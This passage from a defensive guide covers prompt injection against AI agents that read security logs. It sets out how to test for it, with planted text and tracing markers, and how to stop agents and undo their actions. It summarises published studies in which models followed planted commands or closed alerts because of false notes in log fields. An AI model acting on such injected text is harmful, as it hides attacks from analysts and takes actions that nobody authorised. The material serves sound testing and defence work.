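Independent evidence has to come from a search that the attacker's text did not influence. The team can define this search in advance for each type of action, such as a search for recent sensor alerts when the agent asks to isolate a machine. Accurate details from the agent are not enough, because agents in experiments by Pasquini and colleagues supported a planted diagnosis with true facts about the server. A lack of other evidence does not prove that a request is wrong, because a sensor can miss an infection. The approval screen should therefore also show whether the sensor was working.

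Approval should apply to one exact action. If the agent changes the target or extends the period after the analyst agrees, the software should require new approval. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* does this with a digest, a short code computed from the content that a permission covers. Its checkpoint blocks an action if the digest does not match or the permission has expired.

Requests to close an alert need the same screen. If the agent gives an approved test as its reason, the screen must also show the result of a search for that test.

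### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Some injected actions will pass every check, so the SOC must also be able to stop an agent quickly. OpenAI explains that stopping an agent's work and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid access token with another service, while revoking a credential may not stop work already under way. Responders need to do both and then confirm that the work has ended.

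The SANS and AWS guidance recommends acting on four layers at once:

- Identity: revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions.
- Network: block its outbound connections.
- Tools: disable its functions and preserve its current state for investigators.
- Data: restrict its access and record more of its activity.

It also recommends circuit breakers, rules that suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. A suspension is normally easier to reverse than the actions the agent might take if it continued. But an attacker might deliberately trigger the breaker to disable the SOC's triage agent during an intrusion, for example with planted text that causes a burst of refused requests. While the agent is suspended, alerts should go to people or to ordinary detection rules, never into a queue that waits for the agent to return.

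Thresholds based on normal behaviour take time to establish. The guidance advises collecting at least 30 days of data before adjusting detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents have no reliable baseline during that period, which is a good reason to begin with read-only work. Fixed limits, such as two isolations an hour, need no baseline and can apply from the first day.

To undo an agent's actions, the SOC needs a record of them that the agent cannot change. The guidance recommends storing every prompt, tool call and response in such a record. For closed alerts, the SOC should also record which field supplied the reason. If an analyst later discovers that one closure relied on a false note in a username, the team can find and reopen every other alert the agent closed for the same reason.

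## Testing a deployment and reading its results

A SOC has to test its own tool because published attack success rates come from other models, logs and settings. A defensive test sends planted text along the route a real attack would take, from a public input to the tool's report or action.

1. List every field that reaches the model, and who can write to it.
2. Send a harmless marker through each field to find out how far it travels.
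3. Plant test text in the fields that the markers passed through, and test each task separately.
4. Run the same tasks on clean records.
5. Repeat the runs under each access tier.
6. Record every report, query and attempted action, including those that a control refused.

The planted text should have a harmless result if the tool follows it. In LogJack, Shah pointed every planted command at example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. A SOC can run its test in a separate workspace that receives logs through the usual collectors but has no playbooks connected. The text then reaches the tool by a realistic route but cannot mislead colleagues or isolate a real computer.

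### Tracing fields with markers

A SIEM's documentation lists its columns, but an AI security tool may pass only some of them to the model, or shorten them first. A test team can check what arrives by using markers, as AIOpsShield does to find untrusted fields. The team puts a different marker in each field, so that it knows which input produced which record, then searches for each marker in the SIEM, in the model's context and in the final report.

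A short marker of letters and digits can give a misleading result. It may fit in a field that would cut off a sentence, and URL encoding leaves it unchanged but alters text with spaces. The team should also send longer markers with spaces and punctuation.

One application's results are a poor guide to another's. When Pasquini and colleagues sent planted text to their three test applications, every 100 requests produced about 75 records containing it in the social network, 22 in the hotel application and 6 in the shop. (One request could produce several records.)

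Tracing also shows whether a failed injection reached the model. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, the planted text never reached the model in 500 of 2,250 runs. Excluding those runs raises the overall success rate from 16.1% to at least 20.7%.

### Each task, each starting point, each tier

Success rates in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment varied widely between tasks, so a tool that triages safely may still write unsafe summaries. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, also advises evaluators to look at results for each task as well as the total.

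The test text needs the same variety. In LogJack, GPT-4o did not follow an obvious override in any of five trials. Another log entry contained a planted command that cited an invented operating procedure, and GPT-4o issued that command in all five trials.

A team should also test every way the agent can start in production. Pasquini and colleagues ran their hardest target, a Flash agent with GPT-4.1, on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. The attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

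Twenty planted texts, four tasks, three access tiers and five repetitions make 1,200 runs, and an equal number of clean runs brings the total to 2,400. The team can test fewer tiers on tasks in which the model only returns a verdict on a record it already has, because broader access adds little there. Tasks that involve searches or responses need all three tiers.

For each tier, the team should record the queries the model issued and the data it received. If the access controls refused a query prompted by injected text, the permission worked but the model still followed the injection.

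### Why clean records matter

A test made up only of attacks would give a perfect score to a tool that calls everything malicious. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it rewards a tool for dismissing everything when most alerts are false alarms. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of language models in incident analysis, used one set of 35 alerts in which 5 were real attacks and 30 were false alarms. A tool that dismissed every alert in that set would be right 86% of the time and one that escalated every alert would be right 14% of the time, but neither would help distinguish attacks from false alarms. The study also used a balanced set of 50 real and 50 false alerts, and it reports that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms in both sets while still finding most real attacks.

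Three kinds of clean record are useful. Ordinary harmless events reveal false alarms. Attack records without planted text show the tool's baseline rate of missed attacks. Records of tests that the SOC approved show whether the tool has started rejecting every claim of approval, including true ones.

Testing on clean records also helps in interpreting a tool's actions. In LogJack's trials on harmless logs, Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands 44% of the time, so planted text cannot explain all the dangerous commands it issued in the attack trials.

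### Five measures

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | Attack records that the tool closes or calls harmless | All attack records, with and without planted text |
| Altered summaries | Summaries with a false value, a missing attack or unsupported reassurance | All summaries of records with planted text |
| Unauthorised tool calls | Runs with a query or action that the user's task did not require, even if a control refused it | All runs with planted text |
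| False alarms | Harmless records, including approved tests, that the tool calls malicious | All harmless records |
| Loss of useful answers | Questions that the tool answers correctly without a control but not with it | All questions it answers correctly without the control |

The first measure requires running the same attacks with and without planted text. If a tool misses 4 of 100 attacks without the planted text and 19 with it, the planted text accounts for about 15 of the 19 misses.

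Altered summaries are the hardest to count. A summary can hide an attack without using the word "benign", so a search for that word will miss some of them. Suppose a log records an SQL injection attempt against a product page, and the model writes that the server handled 40 requests in five minutes without errors. That may be true, but it leaves out the attack. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, most of the summaries they counted as misleading had no explicit benign label. The search can also flag good summaries, such as one that quotes the planted text as evidence.

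A better method is to list beforehand the facts each summary must contain, such as the type of attack, the true source address, the target and whether somebody needs to act. A grader then checks each summary against the list and the original record. The grader can be another model if people check a large enough sample of its decisions.

### Logs for reconstructing an injection

The test should also check whether an investigator could later work out what happened. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output, tool use and API calls. A SOC needs several more records because it has to trace a report to a single field in a log entry.

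| Record to keep | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| User or agent identity, role and session | Whose permissions the tool used |
| The question, alert or schedule that started the run | What the tool was supposed to do |
| The exact text in the context, with record and field names | Which planted text the model read |
| The original log entries | Whether a filter or the model changed a value |
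| Versions of the model, instructions and filters | Which controls were active |
| Every tool call, with its arguments, result and any refusal | What the model tried to do and what it obtained |
| The full output, approvals, and copies in tickets or agent memory | Who relied on the result and where it spread |

An investigator cannot rely on rerunning a question to find out what the analyst saw, because a model can give different answers to identical input and the vendor may have updated the model since. The stored output is the only sure record.

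Failed tool calls deserve their own alert. David C expects attackers to need several tries to get an injection right, so refused or malformed calls may reveal an attack before it works. *SIEM・SOCでプロンプトインジェクションとシャドーAIを検知する方法 NIST・NCSC・INCDから監視設計を整理* (三村, 2026), a Japanese review of official guidance, suggests watching for sequences of events, such as an unusual tool call just after the model reads outside content. According to the review, the American, British and Israeli agencies it covers don't publish ready-made SIEM queries for this, so each SOC has to write its own.

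These logs contain the attacker's text. If they go into the same SIEM, the AI tool may read the injection again. The SOC should keep them in a store that the tool cannot search.

Customers of a commercial product depend on what the vendor records. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* recommends asking suppliers what logging they offer for prompts, retrieval sources and tool actions. A SOC should ask before it buys, since it may not be able to add missing logging later.

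### Comparing the published rates

The table sets out the main published tests in which log text tried to mislead a model.

| Study | Models | Task and data | Attacker's knowledge or access | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o mini | Three SOC tasks on synthetic logs | Knows that a model reads the logs, but not its prompt | Benign label, misleading summary or advice not to act | 26.6% undefended, 11.8% with fixed answers |
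| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | Log analysis, 12,847 entries | Unspecified in the abstract | One of four aims, from hiding activity to taking over the output | 83.4% undefended, 8.4% with combined controls |
| Shah | Eight models | Finding and fixing faults, 32 handmade entries | No access to the cloud account | First dangerous command matches the planted one | 0% to 86.2%, depending on the model |
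| Pasquini and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Diagnosis and repair in three running applications | No knowledge of internal systems | Proposed repair matches the attacker's | About 90% undefended, 0% with AIOpsShield |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open models | Summaries of 10 to 100 logs | Some texts use terms from the analyst's question | Output meets predefined rules for a breach | 16.1% |
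| Barnes | Four models | Response to a simulated intrusion | Fixed texts in each scenario | Tool call contains a planted value | 15% to 25% for text that fitted the incident |
| Nguyen | One model | Firewall changes by a deployed system | No access to the SOC | Harmful action | 3 of 8 scenarios undefended, 0 of 8 defended |

An average of these rates would have no clear meaning. The undefended rates reported by Pandey and Bhujang and by Karanjai and colleagues have a midpoint of 55%, which does not describe any model, task or attack in either study.

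The rates cannot be used to rank models either, because changing the definition of success can reverse the order even within one study. In LogJack, Qwen3 Coder Next issued the exact planted command in 33.1% of attack trials and Devstral 2 in 15.6%, so Qwen looks about twice as vulnerable. But if any dangerous command counts as a success, Devstral's rate is 57.5% and Qwen's is 41.2%. On harmless logs, Devstral issued dangerous commands only 4% of the time and Qwen never did, so a tendency to issue them without an attack does not explain the reversal.

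Most of the studies also tested models inside the researchers' own software. A commercial product adds its own instructions, filters, search step and permissions, any of which could change the result.

### What a success rate means over repeated attempts

Karanjai and colleagues' 8.4% is the rate for one attempt with their controls in place. If attempts were independent, so that one result had no bearing on the next, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.916 multiplied by itself ten times. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

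1 − (1 − 0.084)^10 ≈ 0.58, or about 58%.

The chance that at least one injection succeeds would be 83% after 20 attempts and almost 99% after 50. An attacker who can plant text in a failed sign-in can make 50 attempts in minutes.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. If 8.4% of the attack texts always work and the rest never do, sending the same text ten times leaves the chance of success at 8.4%. Several planted entries may also land in the same batch, where the model reads them together. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, repetition in a batch of ten logs reduced the success rate. A SOC may also notice the early failures and block the sender. But an attacker who learns from failures can improve the text, making later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

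CAISI recommends testing attacks over several attempts. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, which uses CAISI's earlier name, repeated attempts raised the average success rate in CAISI's experiments from 57% to 80%. If each attempt independently had a 57% chance of success, two attempts would give 82%. The actual rise was probably smaller because tasks differ, with some attacks working almost every time and others almost never. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 show the same pattern. The published success rate is 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, whereas 15 independent attempts would give about 3%.

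The formula is therefore useful as a warning about low rates, but it is a poor forecast. A team can get a better estimate by directly measuring how often testers succeed within ten attempts, and by letting them revise the text between attempts.

### What zero successes can and cannot rule out

Pasquini and colleagues had no successes when they repeated their attacks against AIOpsShield. If they repeated all 180 trials and the trials were independent, the highest true rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which 180 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

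(1 − p)^180 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/180) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. (Shah's limit of 2.3% for no successes in 160 trials is a little higher than this rule gives, because Shah used a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions.)

| Independent trials with no success | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
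| 60 | 4.9% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 1.7%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have a better than 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The first row also applies to graders. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of their grading model's decisions and found no mistakes, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%.

Repeating a test provides weaker evidence than running a new one. The 180 trials consisted of 36 combinations, each run five times. If all five runs of a combination always had the same result, the 180 trials would amount to 36 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 8%. A team with a fixed budget should usually add new texts, fields and tasks before adding repetitions.

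Running more trials does not extend the result to attacks outside the test. The 1.7% limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as those Pasquini and colleagues used, delivered through inputs their crawler found. It does not cover a field the crawler missed, or an attacker who revises the text after studying AIOpsShield, as Nasr and colleagues did with other defences.

### Official guidance on testing

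CAISI gives the most specific advice on testing. It recommends reporting results separately for each task and repeating attempts. It also recommends that evaluators keep expanding shared test sets and adapt their attacks to each new system, because a system that stops known attacks may have other weaknesses. In a later project, CAISI worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The competition covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer, but it was not designed to test SOC products.

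NIST was still developing its guidance on agents when CAISI asked companies how they measure and improve agent security. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI wanted the answers to help it develop evaluation methods and guidelines.

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre covers design and monitoring but contains no test procedure. It advises buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. CISA's logging guidance covers human review and the status of AI output. Neither agency appears to have published a step-by-step injection test for tools that read security logs.

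### Comparisons of commercial products

In 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of how well commercial AI security tools resist prompt injection. The available comparisons either cover other qualities or come from vendors.

SACR, a research firm, ranks 18 products from a market of well over 100 vendors in its *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026), and states that no vendor relationship influenced the ranking. SACR drew on interviews with 20 security leaders, vendor briefings, live demonstrations, surveys and product documentation, and considered factors such as approval controls and audit records. Its description of these methods does not mention an injection test. A high rank is therefore evidence that a product is mature, but little evidence of how it handles a username containing injected instructions.

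UnderDefense's *AI SOC Agents* covers six kinds of attack, including prompt injection. It also scores five products on twelve criteria. The products include CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI and UnderDefense's own product, so the comparison is not independent.

Academic benchmarks come closer to a realistic test but do not compare products. In ALERT-BENCH, from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a system receives one alert and can search a live SIEM for evidence before deciding whether to escalate. The paper compares five ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* compares models.

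A buyer can still compare two products by running the same planted and clean records through both, with equivalent roles and each vendor's permission. Chance could easily explain a small difference, such as one product failing on 3 of 100 planted texts and the other on 7. The buyer would learn more by reading the ten failures to see whether either product closed a serious alert.
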